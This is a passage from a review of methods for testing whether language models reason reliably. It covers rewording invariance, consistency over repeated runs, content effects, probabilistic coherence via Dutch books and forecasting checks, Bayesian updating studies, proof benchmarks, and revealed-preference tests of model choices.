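At high effort, GPT-5.4 was nearly perfect on queues of up to 1,024 people. At 2,048, it was right on 94% of the original presentations but only 65% of the reworded ones, and it was right on both versions for 63% of the queues. At low effort, it gave the same verdict on both versions more often than at high effort, but mostly because it favoured one answer. Its verdicts matched about as often as they would if it gave that answer to nine questions in ten.

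Jiang and Zhai warn that GPT-5.4's failure at 2,048 people may not be due to length alone, because the method of rewording changed at the same point. Up to 1,024 people, the program reworded a block of sentences about those towards the back of the queue, but at 2,048 it chose sentences at random from the whole queue. The test therefore doesn't establish that the model has a limit somewhere between the two lengths.

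The change may have mattered, because when Jiang and Zhai scattered the rewordings through the shorter queues as well, the accuracy of GPT-5.4 without reasoning fell from 82.6% to 74.9%. The block arrangement may make it easier to use the endpoint shortcut, in which a model answers from a single sentence about one of the people at the ends. In that arrangement, the name of the person at the back always begins a sentence of the form "Dan is behind Bob", and the name of the person at the front usually begins one of the form "Amy is in front of Bob", so a model could usually answer by looking at the words after each name. Testing the high setting on scattered rewordings at 1,024 people would show how much of the drop at 2,048 comes from the arrangement. The fall to 94% in the original wording is easier to attribute to length, since the program reworded nothing there.

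The endpoint shortcut also limits what we can conclude from the near-perfect scores. A model can answer these questions by finding the right sentences among a thousand and interpreting them correctly, which is a useful skill but a different one from drawing a long chain of inferences. Questions about two people in the middle of the queue would be harder to answer this way. Researchers also disagree about whether a decline on larger problems shows that a capacity is missing.

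Jiang and Zhai also tried their method on a second family of problems, in which the model has to decide whether a goal follows from a set of rules about invented words. Each problem has two versions, with the rules written either as "If a and b, then c" or as "c holds whenever a ...". Qwen3.5-27B, answering without extended reasoning, got both versions right on 95.5% of problems with four rules but on only 39% of problems with 128. Each of the eight models tested got one version right and the other wrong on between 18% and 32% of problems. Each model's overall accuracy still differed by less than two points between the versions, because errors in the two directions almost cancelled out.

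GPT-5.4's record at high effort is good evidence only that it can answer endpoint questions about queues of up to 1,024 people in these presentations. To extend the conclusion to other questions or wordings, a tester needs either more cases or an independent reason to think the model is using the rule.

### Random slips and fixed gaps

A model that is right 98% of the time might slip occasionally on any question, or it might always fail on the same 2%. The difference matters to users because asking again helps with random slips but not with consistent failures. *Humanity's First Exam* provides data on this because it ran every question six times. The test has 136 families of four questions, each with an original and three variants. In one family, the model sees coloured lettering and must name the colours of certain letters, such as the second letter of every word or all the vowels. Unlike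 Jiang and Zhai's presentations, the variants can have different right answers, so the test measures robust correctness but not invariance.

The main score, family pass^4, estimates the chance that a model would get all four questions right on four tries each. If c of the six runs on a question were right, the chance that four runs picked at random from the six were all right is

pass^4 = C(c, 4) / C(6, 4),

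where C(c, 4) is the number of ways to choose four runs from c. This equals 1 if all six runs were right, 1/3 if five were and 1/15 if four were. With three or fewer it is zero. Family pass^4 is the product of the four questions' values. A model that makes a single mistake in the 24 runs on a family has an accuracy of 96% on it, but a family pass^4 of only 1/3.

Family pass@4, the lenient counterpart of family pass^4, estimates the chance of at least one right answer in 16 tries, four on each of four questions. All 18 models scored between 98.5% and 100% on it, but their family pass^4 scores ranged from 92.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra down to 18.6% for Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite.

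The paper concludes from the gap that when top models fail these tasks, it is rarely because they lack the underlying ability. The lenient score is weak evidence for that, because one success in 16 tries can easily be luck. A model with a one-in-five chance of guessing the number of objects in a picture would be right at least once in 16 guesses 97% of the time.

The pattern of the errors is more informative. Astra was right on 97.8% of single tries. If its errors were independent and equally likely on every try, it would get 16 right in a row 0.978¹⁶ of the time, or about 70%. It actually did so 92.4% of the time. A weaker assumption is that some questions are harder for the model than others, but the four questions in a family are unrelated. The predicted score is then the average pass^4 for single questions, raised to the fourth power. For Astra that is 0.975⁴, or 90.4%, which is close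 to the actual score. The same calculations give similar results for three other models.

| Model | Right on a single try | Prediction if all 16 tries are independent | Prediction if only the four questions are independent | Actual family pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 70.1% | 90.4% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 48.7% | 77.4% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 22.9% | 59.4% | 63.0% |
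| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 1.0% | 13.8% | 25.6% |

Random slips would have produced much lower scores than these, so the errors must be concentrated on certain questions. Almost all of Astra's errors came from roughly 11 of the 544 questions, which it consistently failed, and it was reliable on nearly all the others. Averaged over the 18 models, about half of the shortfall in family pass^4 came from questions that a model got wrong on all six runs, and the other half from questions it sometimes got right.

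These gaps usually covered only part of a family of questions. Astra's 11 or so failed questions were spread over about ten families. Among the top 12 models, between 61% and 85% of the families with any error had only one wrong answer out of four. A model that could not count objects at all should also fail the other counting questions in the family. GPT-6 Luna is a partial exception. Its score is almost twice what we would expect if the questions were unrelated, so its failures tended to occur in the same families.

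Different companies' models also tended to fail the same question. In one family about spatial relationships, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. The models gave 78 wrong answers in 108 runs of that variant, and 11 wrong answers to the other three questions combined. The models may share a weakness that this variant exposes, or the variant may simply be harder. It was checked for ambiguity, but people were tested only on the original question in each family, so nobody knows whether people would find the variant as easy as the original.

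The test is a collection of likely weak points, because the authors kept a question only if at least one model in a panel had failed it. Its scores are therefore not failure rates for ordinary use. Most of the models they evaluated came out after they had finished collecting questions, so the selection did not target those models directly. A few of the failures were refusals or other missing answers rather than wrong answers. Claude Opus 5.5 declined to answer in 1.6% of its runs, and its family score would rise from 63.0% to 67.4% if these refusals and other missing answers counted as correct.

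Much of the failure has little to do with inference. One judge model classified 73% of the wrong answers as errors of visual perception, and a second classified 72% that way. The most common of these errors were misjudging a position or direction and miscounting objects. A model that overlooks a mug but counts the others correctly gets the wrong answer without reasoning badly. Only two of the 136 families test multi-step logical deduction. Models almost always solved the original questions in those two families, although people found them harder than any other kind.

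Extra reasoning also helped much more on mathematical and algorithmic families than on vision families. From low to high effort, Gemini 4 Carbon's score rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on the first group but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on the second. More reasoning can correct a faulty procedure, but it apparently does little when the model has misread the picture.

About 8% of the wrong answers bear more directly on reasoning, because in these the model either accepted a false premise or gave the standard answer to a well-known puzzle although the question had changed an important detail. We would expect a model that relies on recall to give the standard answer to an altered puzzle. Only a variant with a different right answer can reveal this, because the recalled answer would still be correct if the rewording left the right answer unchanged.

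### Plausible and implausible content

Changing a problem's subject matter while keeping its structure tests whether a model relies on that structure. Believable content affects how models judge arguments. Psychologists call this a content effect, and it also appears when models have to work out who did what in a sentence.

*The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (Madhusudan, Chen and Emami, 2025) tests models on sentences with clauses nested inside one another. "The cat that the dog chased meowed" has one nested clause, "The cat that the dog that the boy saw chased meowed" has two, and the deepest sentences in the test have six. Half of the 360 sentences describe plausible events. The other half have the same grammar but assign actions to the wrong characters, as in "The waiter that the mailman seated delivered mail". A model could work out who chased the cat just from knowing that dogs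 chase cats, but knowing what mailmen do won't help it work out who seated the waiter.

The researchers asked 9,720 questions about these sentences. Without extended reasoning, DeepSeek-V3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash did about equally well on both kinds of sentence with one or two nested clauses. From three clauses on, they did better on the plausible sentences, and the average difference grew to just over nine points at six clauses. As the grammar became harder to follow, the models seem to have relied more on what usually happens.

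The size and direction of the effect depended on the question. When asked what a character did, the models were right 78.8% of the time for plausible sentences and 51.2% for implausible ones. The difference was just 1.8 points when the question identified a character only by its part in the event, for example by asking what the one that was chased did. When asked about the consequences of a character's involvement, the models did slightly better on implausible sentences (20.4%) than on plausible ones (14.8%). Madhusudan and colleagues suggest that familiar associations led the models to wrong answers on these questions. That would fit the other results, because an association helps only when it points to the right answer, but scores this low on both kinds of sentence may have other causes.

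Extended reasoning nearly removed the effect in one case, Claude on the easiest questions. With six-clause sentences, it raised Claude's accuracy from 80.9% to 94.6% on plausible sentences and from 43.0% to 91.9% on implausible ones. Gemini and DeepSeek, by contrast, gained more on the plausible sentences than on the implausible ones. In one trace, Gemini concluded that nobody in the sentence had read the mailman his rights, although the grammar clearly shows that the teacher had. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and the researchers ran the reasoning versions only once.

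The two sets of sentences match in grammar but not in vocabulary, so plausibility may not explain the whole difference. GPT-4 wrote the plausible sentences, while an algorithm built the implausible ones by swapping verbs between characters. Some of the phrases, such as "trumpeted at" and "pedaled past", are awkward as well as implausible. A better test would use the same words in both sets and change only who does what, but the researchers had too much trouble finding enough suitable verbs. Their comparison with people is also too small to help. It had 24 volunteers, and each result came from three people answering questions about a single sentence.

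Invented words avoid misleading associations. Jiang and Zhai replaced the relations in their ordering problems with made-up ones. Qwen3.5-27B was right on 87.1% of the problems in which one person was "more zorbic than" another, so it did not need a familiar relation to put people in order. It was right on only 54.6% of the reworded problems in which people stood "vorpward" or "morpward" of one another, even though the prompt explained that the two words were opposites. Every other model tested on these directions had similar trouble. The familiar form "more … than" may have helped by indicating how the relation works, whereas the invented directions required the models to apply a new rule from the prompt.

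## Can reasoning be assessed without knowing the right answers?

A tester has to know the order of the people in a queue to score a model's answers about it. Many important questions have no answer key, either because experts disagree or because the event hasn't happened yet. A tester can still ask several logically related questions and check whether the replies could all be true together. If a model says that Amy is in front of Bob, Bob is in front of Dan, and Dan is in front of Amy, at least one reply is wrong, whatever the real order is.

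A model's answers can be coherent, meaning that they could all be true together, and still be false. Suppose one model gets the order of a 20-person queue exactly backwards. Its answers about who is in front of whom in each of the 190 pairs are coherent, but all of them are wrong. Another model gets 189 pairs right but puts the last person in front of the first. Its answers are incoherent, because the other 189 together imply that the first person is in front of the last. A tester who looked only for contradictions would prefer the first model.

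### Betting against a model's probabilities

The probabilities a model states can also conflict with one another. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) proposes testing them with a theorem by the statistician Bruno de Finetti. The test treats each stated probability as the price of a ticket that pays 1 if the event happens, and lets an opponent buy or sell tickets at those prices.

Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.6 to rain tomorrow and 0.5 to no rain. An opponent sells it a ticket on each outcome, priced at 0.60 and 0.50, and collects 1.10. Exactly one ticket will pay out 1, so the opponent gains 0.10, or 0.05 per ticket, whatever the weather. A set of bets that guarantees a profit in this way is called a Dutch book.

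De Finetti proved that no Dutch book exists against a finite set of stated probabilities if and only if some probability distribution would produce all of them. To measure how far a model falls short, let pᵢ be its probability for event Eᵢ and bᵢ the opponent's stake, positive for buying and negative for selling. If the world turns out to be in state ω, the opponent's profit is

Π(ω) = Σ bᵢ(1[Eᵢ happens in ω] − pᵢ),

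where the bracket is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The sure loss L(p) is the largest profit that the opponent can guarantee in every state with stakes totalling at most one unit:

L(p) = max over b of min over ω of Π(ω), with Σ|bᵢ| ≤ 1.

In the example, the opponent sells half a ticket on each event. If it rains, the profit is −0.5(1 − 0.6) − 0.5(0 − 0.5) = 0.05, and the profit is the same if it stays dry. No other stakes guarantee more. L(p) is zero exactly when the probabilities are coherent, and a computer can find L(p) quickly by linear programming, a standard optimization method.

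The sure loss also sets a minimum for the model's error. By the duality theorem of linear programming, L(p) equals the smallest amount by which each stated probability must be allowed to move for the set to become coherent. Here, 0.6 can move to 0.55 and 0.5 to 0.45. The probabilities that the evidence supports must be coherent, so a tester can tell without a weather forecast that at least one of the model's two figures is off by 0.05 or more. There is no corresponding maximum, since a model that gives 0.99 to rain and 0.01 to no rain is coherent even if the next day is dry.

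Many coherence tests check only some of the consequences of probability theory. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.5 to rain in Boston, 0.5 to rain in New York, 0.3 to rain in both and 0.9 to rain in at least one. These answers pass simple checks, because the probability for both cities is no higher than the probability for either city, and the probability for at least one is no higher than the sum of the two. But the probabilities for the two cities should have the same sum as the probabilities for "both" and "at least one". The first sum is 1.0 and the second is 1.2, which gives a sure loss of 0.05.

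De Finetti's condition leaves no such gaps because it is both necessary and sufficient. If L(p) is zero, some probability distribution fits every figure the model gave, so no further test could show that those figures conflict with probability theory. This guarantee covers only the replies collected, and asking about one more event might reveal a conflict. Asking about unrelated events reveals very little, because almost any probabilities for them are coherent. Andrews suggests generating groups of closely related events, keeping the model in one role throughout each group, and counting it as a violation if rewording a question changes the answer. Similar theorems apply to choices.

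### Which models ought to be coherent?

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, argue that demands for coherence apply to some language models and not to others. The demands apply only to things with beliefs, which are states that are defective if false. A toaster has no beliefs, so it isn't irrational. The standard for a model trained only to predict text is how well it predicts. Because its training text is full of contradictions, it may meet that standard while tending to produce both a claim and its negation.

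Developers train chatbots further, partly by rewarding truthful answers. Hofweber and colleagues argue that this makes truth part of what the model's internal states are for, so these states can be beliefs and ought to be coherent. The same may hold for models connected to the world by a camera and for models trained on text chosen for its truth. But they acknowledge that human raters reward what the raters believe to be true, and raters can be mistaken.

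The link from truth to coherence is simple for plain beliefs, since a claim and its negation cannot both be true. For degrees of belief, Hofweber and colleagues use an argument by the philosopher James Joyce, who measured inaccuracy by the Brier score. This score adds up the squared distances between the stated probabilities and the outcomes, counting 1 for an event that happens and 0 for one that doesn't. Suppose one incoherent pair of probabilities is 0.6 for rain and 0.5 for no rain, and a coherent pair is 0.55 and 0.45. If it rains, the incoherent pair scores 0.4² + 0.5² = 0.41 and the coherent pair 0.405. If it stays dry, the scores are 0.61 and 0.605, so the coherent pair is more accurate either way. Joyce showed that for every incoherent set of probabilities, there is a coherent set that is more accurate whatever happens.

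A tester can ask a model for its probabilities or work them out from how it answers. To work them out, Hofweber and colleagues ask the model whether a claim is true and compare the total probability of replies that agree with the total for replies that disagree. If "yes", "indeed" and similar replies have a total probability of 0.30, "no" and similar replies have 0.20, and the rest goes to evasions, the model's degree of belief is 0.30/(0.30 + 0.20) = 0.6. They then ask about the claim's negation separately. The method assumes that the model answers honestly.

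Even when the norm applies, the cause of incoherence is hard to identify. A chatbot may contradict itself because it reasons badly or because it learned the contradictions in its training text. In related experiments with partly artificial text, Hofweber and colleagues found that the incoherence of a model's probabilities appeared to track the incoherence of its training text. Contradictory replies cannot all be right whatever the cause, so someone deciding whether to rely on them does not need to know it. The cause matters more to someone asking whether the model can reason, since a model that repeats conflicting sources might still resolve the conflict when asked to think it through.

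### Forecasts

Coherence tests suit forecasting because the answers aren't known until later. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) took questions from prediction markets and news articles and had a model build related questions from them, such as a question's negation or the combination of two questions. They built forecasters from eight models from 2024, including GPT-4o and OpenAI's o1-mini, and put 5,000 groups of questions to most of the forecasters. All the original questions had since been settled, so they could also compare coherence with accuracy.

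Their main measure is the profit that an opponent could guarantee in a market with logarithmic payoffs. For a probability p and a probability q for the negation, it is

−2 log(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)).

The logarithmic measure gives 0.010 for the pair 0.6 and 0.5, and 0.057 for the pair 0.89 and 0.01. Both totals differ from 1 by 0.10, so Andrews's sure loss is 0.05 for each. The logarithmic measure is stricter near 0 and 1, where a few percentage points can be the difference between a rare event and a nearly impossible one. Paleka and colleagues counted a violation whenever the measure reached 0.01, the value for the first pair.

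The table gives o1-mini's violation rates and the correlation between incoherence and Brier score across the forecasters that did no worse than random guessing. A positive correlation means that less coherent forecasters tended to be less accurate. The last column, worked out from the conditions, shows whether a forecaster would pass by answering 50% to everything.

| Check | Condition | o1-mini violations, market / news | Correlation with Brier score, market / news | Always 50% |
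|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 58% / 52% | 0.60 / −0.36 | Passes |
| Paraphrase | Same probability when reworded | 56% / 53% | 0.57 / 0.13 | Passes |
| Consequence | If A implies B, P(A) ≤ P(B) | 27% / 18% | 0.51 / 0.21 | Passes |
| And-or | P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B) | 65% / 57% | 0.20 / 0.02 | Passes |
| And | P(A and B) within the limits set by P(A) and P(B) | 24% / 23% | 0.68 / 0.54 | Passes |
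| Or | P(A or B) within the limits set by P(A) and P(B) | 48% / 48% | 0.14 / −0.24 | Passes |
| But | P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B and not A) | 60% / 63% | 0.20 / 0.63 | Fails |
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 41% / 66% | 0.92 / 0.71 | Fails |
| Double conditional | The same for three events | 30% / 54% | 0.78 / 0.75 | Fails |
| Expected evidence | P(A) = the average of P(A given B) and P(A given not B), weighted by P(B) | 47% / 45% | 0.20 / −0.11 | Passes |

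With all ten checks combined, the correlation was 0.62 on market questions and 0.49 on news questions. Coherence therefore helps predict accuracy, but how much depends on the check. The two conditional checks predicted accuracy best on both sets of questions, and they are among the three that a forecaster cannot pass by always answering 50%. That makes sense, because passing a check is little evidence of knowledge if an uninformative answer would also pass. However, the "and" check, which a forecaster can pass by always answering 50%, also predicted accuracy fairly well.

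The correlations come from a small number of forecasters, and stronger models may be better at both consistency and forecasting. For comparison, the forecasters' error rates on MMLU, a general knowledge benchmark, correlated with the Brier score at 0.55 and 0.38. The models are also two years old, so o1-mini's violation rates can't be used to estimate those of current models.

Paleka and colleagues also tried to improve GPT-4o-mini by making its forecasts coherent. Their program asked it related questions, found the nearest coherent probabilities by their measure, and returned the adjusted forecast for the original question. The forecasts became more coherent on the checks used for the adjustment, but they did not reliably become more coherent on other checks or more accurate. This is consistent with Joyce's result, which concerns the total score on a group of questions rather than the score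 on each one. If it rains, moving the forecast for rain from 0.6 to 0.55 makes that forecast worse, and only an improvement in the forecast for no rain offsets the loss.

Training can also raise coherence without adding any knowledge of the world. *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning* (Betz and Richardson, 2023) reports that small models trained on artificial texts were inconsistent overall, but that further training on texts they generated themselves gradually made their degrees of belief coherent. Training for accuracy can raise coherence too. Andrews cites an experiment in which rewarding a model for accurate forecasts made it more coherent, although it had not been trained for coherence. Coherence is therefore better evidence of accuracy when developers have not trained the model to pass coherence tests.

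### Changing beliefs

A reasoner's beliefs should also fit together over time. Someone who expects to be more confident of rain an hour from now, without knowing what they will learn, has reason to be more confident already. Statisticians call the corresponding condition the martingale property. If θₙ is a model's set of probabilities for the possible answers after n steps, then

E[θₙ₊ₖ | the first n steps] = θₙ.

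The probabilities may change, but their expected future value must equal their present value.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, tested this by having small open models answer the same multiple-choice question many times in one sequence, with each answer added to the input for the next. The model receives no new information about the question, so its average probabilities should stay level. When Llama 3.1 8B answered a question from CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, its average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Settling is necessary for the martingale property but does not prove that it holds.

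The answers Llama settled on in long sequences were right for 50.0% of CommonsenseQA questions, compared with 78.0% when it answered once in the ordinary way. Starting the sequence with five ordinary answers reduced the drift and brought accuracy back to 78.0%. The size of the drop in accuracy suggests that the unusual instruction changed Llama's answers, and the instruction may also have caused part of the drift.

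Less drift did not consistently improve calibration either. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the answers it gives a 70% probability are right. On CommonsenseQA, the five starting answers raised the average calibration error from 0.127 to 0.197. Adding training that penalised drift lowered it to 0.067, with 77.0% of answers right. Kim and colleagues describe the martingale property as necessary for Bayesian reasoning but not enough for good calibration.

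Under Bayes' rule, the probability of a hypothesis after new evidence arrives should be proportional to its old probability multiplied by the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) compares models with this rule. In each of five rounds, a simulated user chooses one of three flights based on hidden preferences about departure time, duration, stops and price. The model has to infer the preferences and recommend flights from new sets of three.

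An ideal program starts with 624 equally likely sets of preferences and applies Bayes' rule after each choice. It recommended the right flight 58% of the time after one round and 81% after five. It cannot do better because five choices don't fully reveal what a user wants. Its recommendations are therefore a standard for what the evidence supports, even when they turn out to be wrong.

Google's Gemma 2 9B scored 37% after both the first and the last round, barely above the 33% expected from guessing. The larger Llama 3 70B rose from 45% to 58%, and human participants rose from 39% to 47%. When Qiu and colleagues trained Gemma on the users' true choices, its scores rose to 50% after one round and 61% after five. Training it instead on the ideal program's recommendations raised them to 57% and 76%, even though many of those recommendations were wrong. The recommendations seem to have taught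 Gemma what to conclude from limited evidence, while the true choices often depended on preferences that nobody could have inferred yet.

The trained Gemma also did better with hotels (66%, up from 37%) and with real products in an online shop (73%, up from 54%). These tasks also require inferring preferences from choices, so the results do not show that it had become better at other kinds of reasoning.

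Qiu and colleagues also asked the models to rate the user's preferences, for example from 1 to 5 for price. Recommendations calculated from these ratings were generally better than the ones the models gave directly. The models could therefore report more about the user's preferences than they used in their recommendations. Detecting this kind of incoherence requires comparing the two sets of replies.

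In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) looked for the same gap inside the trained versions of Gemma. The version trained on the ideal program agreed with that program on 84% of recommendations, while the version trained on true choices agreed with it on 69%. Changing the order of the evidence made no significant difference to either version, as Bayes' rule requires. The researchers then used probes, simple statistical models that estimate a quantity from a network's internal activity, to recover each version's beliefs about the user.

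The first version's recommendations were about as good as its recovered beliefs allowed. The second had less accurate beliefs and did not make full use of them. Transplanting the first version's beliefs into the second improved its recommendations, but they were still worse than the first's, so the two forms of training had also affected how the model turned beliefs into advice. These results are better evidence about the reasoning process than right answers alone, although they come from small models doing one task.

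Hofweber and colleagues doubt that norms for updating beliefs apply to current models, because it is unclear what would count as evidence for a system without perception. This is less of a problem when a model recommends things to a user, since the user's choices are in the conversation and are clearly relevant to what the model should recommend next.

### Contradictions between a proof and a verdict

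*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) extends the idea of coherence from beliefs to steps of reasoning. Its benchmark, ProofGrid, has 15 tasks in which models write proofs, check them, or reconstruct hidden or missing parts. Most problems use only abstract logical formulas, so knowledge of the world doesn't help. The model is given the conclusion and has to prove it, and a program checks each step. Arkoudas and Batzoglou tested 24 models. The newest of these, such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1, have since been superseded.

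One writing task has 300 problems. In each step, the model states a formula and cites up to five earlier formulas that are supposed to imply it, and a solver checks whether they do. The task allows only five because OpenAI models had tried to derive the conclusion from all the premises in a single step, which leaves all the reasoning to the solver.

Arkoudas and Batzoglou score the proofs in two ways. For the strict score, they accept only proofs that are correct as written. For the repaired score, they overlook minor slips and look for the first serious error. In this task, the repairs are mostly to notation.

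| Model | Repaired score | Strict score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72% | 67% |
| GPT-5.2 | 53% | 49% |
| Grok-4 | 48% | 36% |
| GPT-5.1 | 46% | 41% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44% | 41% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 21% | 8% |
| o4-mini | 6% | 4% |

The choice of score matters far more in another writing task, which requires the model to name the exact rule behind each step. Gemini 3.1's repaired score was nearly perfect even on the longer problems, but the strict scores of the top three models were only 44%, 12% and 3%. In this task the repaired score also allows small logical errors, so it measures how often a model found a roughly correct plan for a proof. This is arguably closer to the model's competence, but it gives credit for arguments that are invalid as written. A model can also make few small errors but plan poorly. Claude Opus 4.5 made the fewest repairable errors per line in this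 task, at 3.9%, yet like many of the models, it seldom found a proof.

Success also varied with the type of problem. On the 300-problem task, no model solved 40% of the problems whose premises in effect require at least half of a set of links to be chosen but allow only fewer than half. The contradiction appears only when all the formulas are counted together. These problems were often smaller than ones the models solved easily, so length does not explain the difficulty. By contrast, Gemini 3.1 recognised more than a dozen problems as disguised puzzles about colouring a map-like network, and solved them that way. Prior knowledge can therefore help even when problems are written in abstract notation, though recognising the hidden puzzle also takes reasoning.

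Many failed proofs contained mistakes that the same model could recognise elsewhere. In one proof, GPT-5.2 inferred A15 from "A16 or A15". When asked separately whether that inference is valid, it consistently answered no and gave the correct counterexample, in which A16 is true and A15 is false. Gemini 3.1 made an equally basic mistake when it inferred A4 from A10 and "if A4 then A10".

Arkoudas and Batzoglou call this epistemic instability and measure it with an Epistemic Stability Index. The index compares a model's judgements across related tasks, in particular the steps it uses in its proofs and whether it judges such steps valid in isolation. They find high instability even in leading models, including models that do well on an individual task.

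Any comparison of this kind depends heavily on which steps it includes. Suppose a model writes a 50-step proof with one invalid step, and judges every step correctly in isolation. Its verdicts conflict with its proof on 2% of all steps but on 100% of invalid steps. The 2% measures how often the model contradicts itself, and the 100% measures how often it could have caught its own mistakes.

A model that accepted the step from "A16 or A15" to A15 in both settings would be more stable than GPT-5.2 but a worse reasoner. GPT-5.2's contradiction suggests that it can apply the relevant rule but failed to do so in the middle of a long proof. A tester could ask a model about each step of an argument separately and use such contradictions to find errors, even in arguments that no program can check. This method would miss any error the model makes both times.

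## Does the model reason well about what to do?

A model could judge correctly that rain is likely, that an umbrella keeps people dry and that the user wants to stay dry, then advise the user to leave the umbrella at home. These beliefs are consistent with each other, so a test of inference would not reveal the fault. To find it, a tester has to know the goal, the options and the model's choice.

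The aim is usually the hardest of these to establish. *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes a one-off prisoner's dilemma among its tests of practical rationality. Each of two players gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. The benchmark counts betrayal as the rational choice, which is right for a player who wants only the highest payoff for itself. A model that gives weight to the other player's payoff has a good reason to cooperate, but it would lose marks for cooperating.

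Testers can avoid assuming an aim by checking whether any single aim would explain all of a model's choices. They can also state the aim in the prompt and check whether the model's choice serves it.

### Choices that no single aim explains

Economists can see what people buy but not what they want, so they infer preferences from purchases. If a shopper buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another, the purchase reveals that she likes the first at least as much. The Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP) rules out purchases that reveal conflicting preferences.

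Suppose a model spends its whole budget wₜ on the basket xₜ at prices pₜ. The purchase reveals a preference for xₜ over every basket that would have cost no more than wₜ. Preferences also carry over, so if the choices reveal a preference for the first basket over the second and for the second over the third, they reveal one for the first over the third. GARP then requires that

if the choices reveal a preference for xₜ over xₛ, then pₛ·xₜ ≥ wₛ,

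where pₛ·xₜ is the cost of xₜ at the prices at which the model bought xₛ. In words, the preferred basket must not have been the cheaper one when the model bought the other.

The following two purchases, each from a budget of 10, violate GARP.

| Prices of the two goods | Quantities bought | Cost | Cost of the other basket |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 2 and 4 | 10 | 8 |
| 2 and 1 | 4 and 2 | 10 | 8 |

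Both times, the model bought more of the more expensive good and passed over a basket that cost 2 less. The first purchase reveals a preference for (2, 4) over (4, 2), and the second reveals the opposite. A trader could exploit this by buying each basket where it costs 8 and selling it to the model where it costs 10. If the model had instead bought (4, 3) at the first prices and (3, 4) at the second, its choices would not have conflicted, because each basket would have cost 11 when the model bought the other.

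Afriat's theorem connects GARP with aims. Choices satisfy GARP if and only if they maximise some utility function, a rule that gives every basket a score and gives higher scores for larger quantities. As Andrews explains, a computer can check this by looking for a score uₜ and a positive number λₜ for each purchase such that

uₛ − uₜ ≤ λₜ pₜ·(xₛ − xₜ)

for every pair of purchases. In the example, the first purchase requires u₂ − u₁ ≤ −2λ₁, and the second requires u₁ − u₂ ≤ −2λ₂. Adding the two gives 0 ≤ −2(λ₁ + λ₂), which is impossible because both λs are positive. No aim on which more is better could explain both purchases.

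Economists measure how serious a violation is with the critical cost efficiency index. They count a purchase as revealing a preference only over baskets that would have cost at most a fraction e of the budget, and the index is the largest e at which the conflict disappears. In the example, each rejected basket would have cost 8 from a budget of 10. The conflict remains at e = 0.9 but disappears at e = 0.8, because GARP permits the choices when every rejected basket is exactly at the limit. The index is therefore 0.8. Consistent choices score 1, but choices that violate GARP can also score 1 if a rejected basket cost exactly as much as the chosen one. Andrews proves that drawing the prices at random makes such ties almost impossible.

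A high score is not strong evidence of deliberation. A model that always spends half its budget on each of two goods scores a perfect 1, because its choices maximise the product of the two quantities. It may follow this rule without considering what either good is for.

### Beliefs and aims together

A model might state coherent probabilities and have consistent preferences but fail to combine them. To detect this, Andrews recommends a condition by the economists Echenique and Saito. The model divides a budget between tickets that pay out in different circumstances, such as a ticket that pays 1 unit of money if it rains and another that pays the same if it stays dry. The choices meet the condition if and only if we can explain them all with a single set of probabilities and a single way of valuing money, in which each extra unit is worth no more than the one before.

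Suppose a model with 10 to spend buys four rain tickets at 2 each and two dry tickets at 1 each. Buying more rain tickets at twice the price makes sense only if rain is at least twice as likely as dry weather. With 100 to spend and the prices swapped, the model buys 20 rain tickets and 40 dry ones, which makes sense only if dry weather is at least twice as likely as rain. These choices satisfy GARP, because the second basket would have cost 80 at the first prices and the model had only 10. They fail Echenique and Saito's condition, because they require different odds of rain and the size of the budget doesn't affect those odds.

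As of August 2026, Andrews knew of no experiment that had applied this condition to language models. He cites related work by Yamin and colleagues, who asked models for probabilities and then gave them decisions to make. The stated probabilities did not fully explain the models' choices, so asking a model what it expects is not a reliable way to learn which expectations guide its decisions.

### Wording, roles and extra reasoning

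GPT-3.5 scored almost perfectly in an early application of GARP to a language model. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, had it divide 100 points between two goods in sets of 25 choices with random prices. The four pairs of goods were two risky assets, money now and money in a month, money for itself and money for someone else, and meat and tomatoes. In 10,000 choices, its average index was above 0.997 for each pair, according to Andrews, and higher than that of people given the same tasks.

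GPT-3.5's scores fell significantly when Chen and colleagues quoted prices as points per unit instead of units per point, although the model could afford the same baskets. They also fell when it had to pick one of 11 listed baskets. GPT-3.5 is long out of date, but the experiment is still a useful warning that a model can choose less consistently in one format than in another. Andrews also notes that a test with two goods and fairly few budgets is easier than one with many goods.

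Assigning the model a role can also affect its consistency. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-3.5's scores held up when they told it to decide as, for example, a young child or an elderly person. Andrews reports that Wen (2025) found a substantial loss of consistency with specialist roles such as "economist" or "biotechnology expert". If a tester mixes roles within one set of choices, such as a cautious pensioner and a speculator, the combined choices can violate GARP even when each role's choices are consistent.

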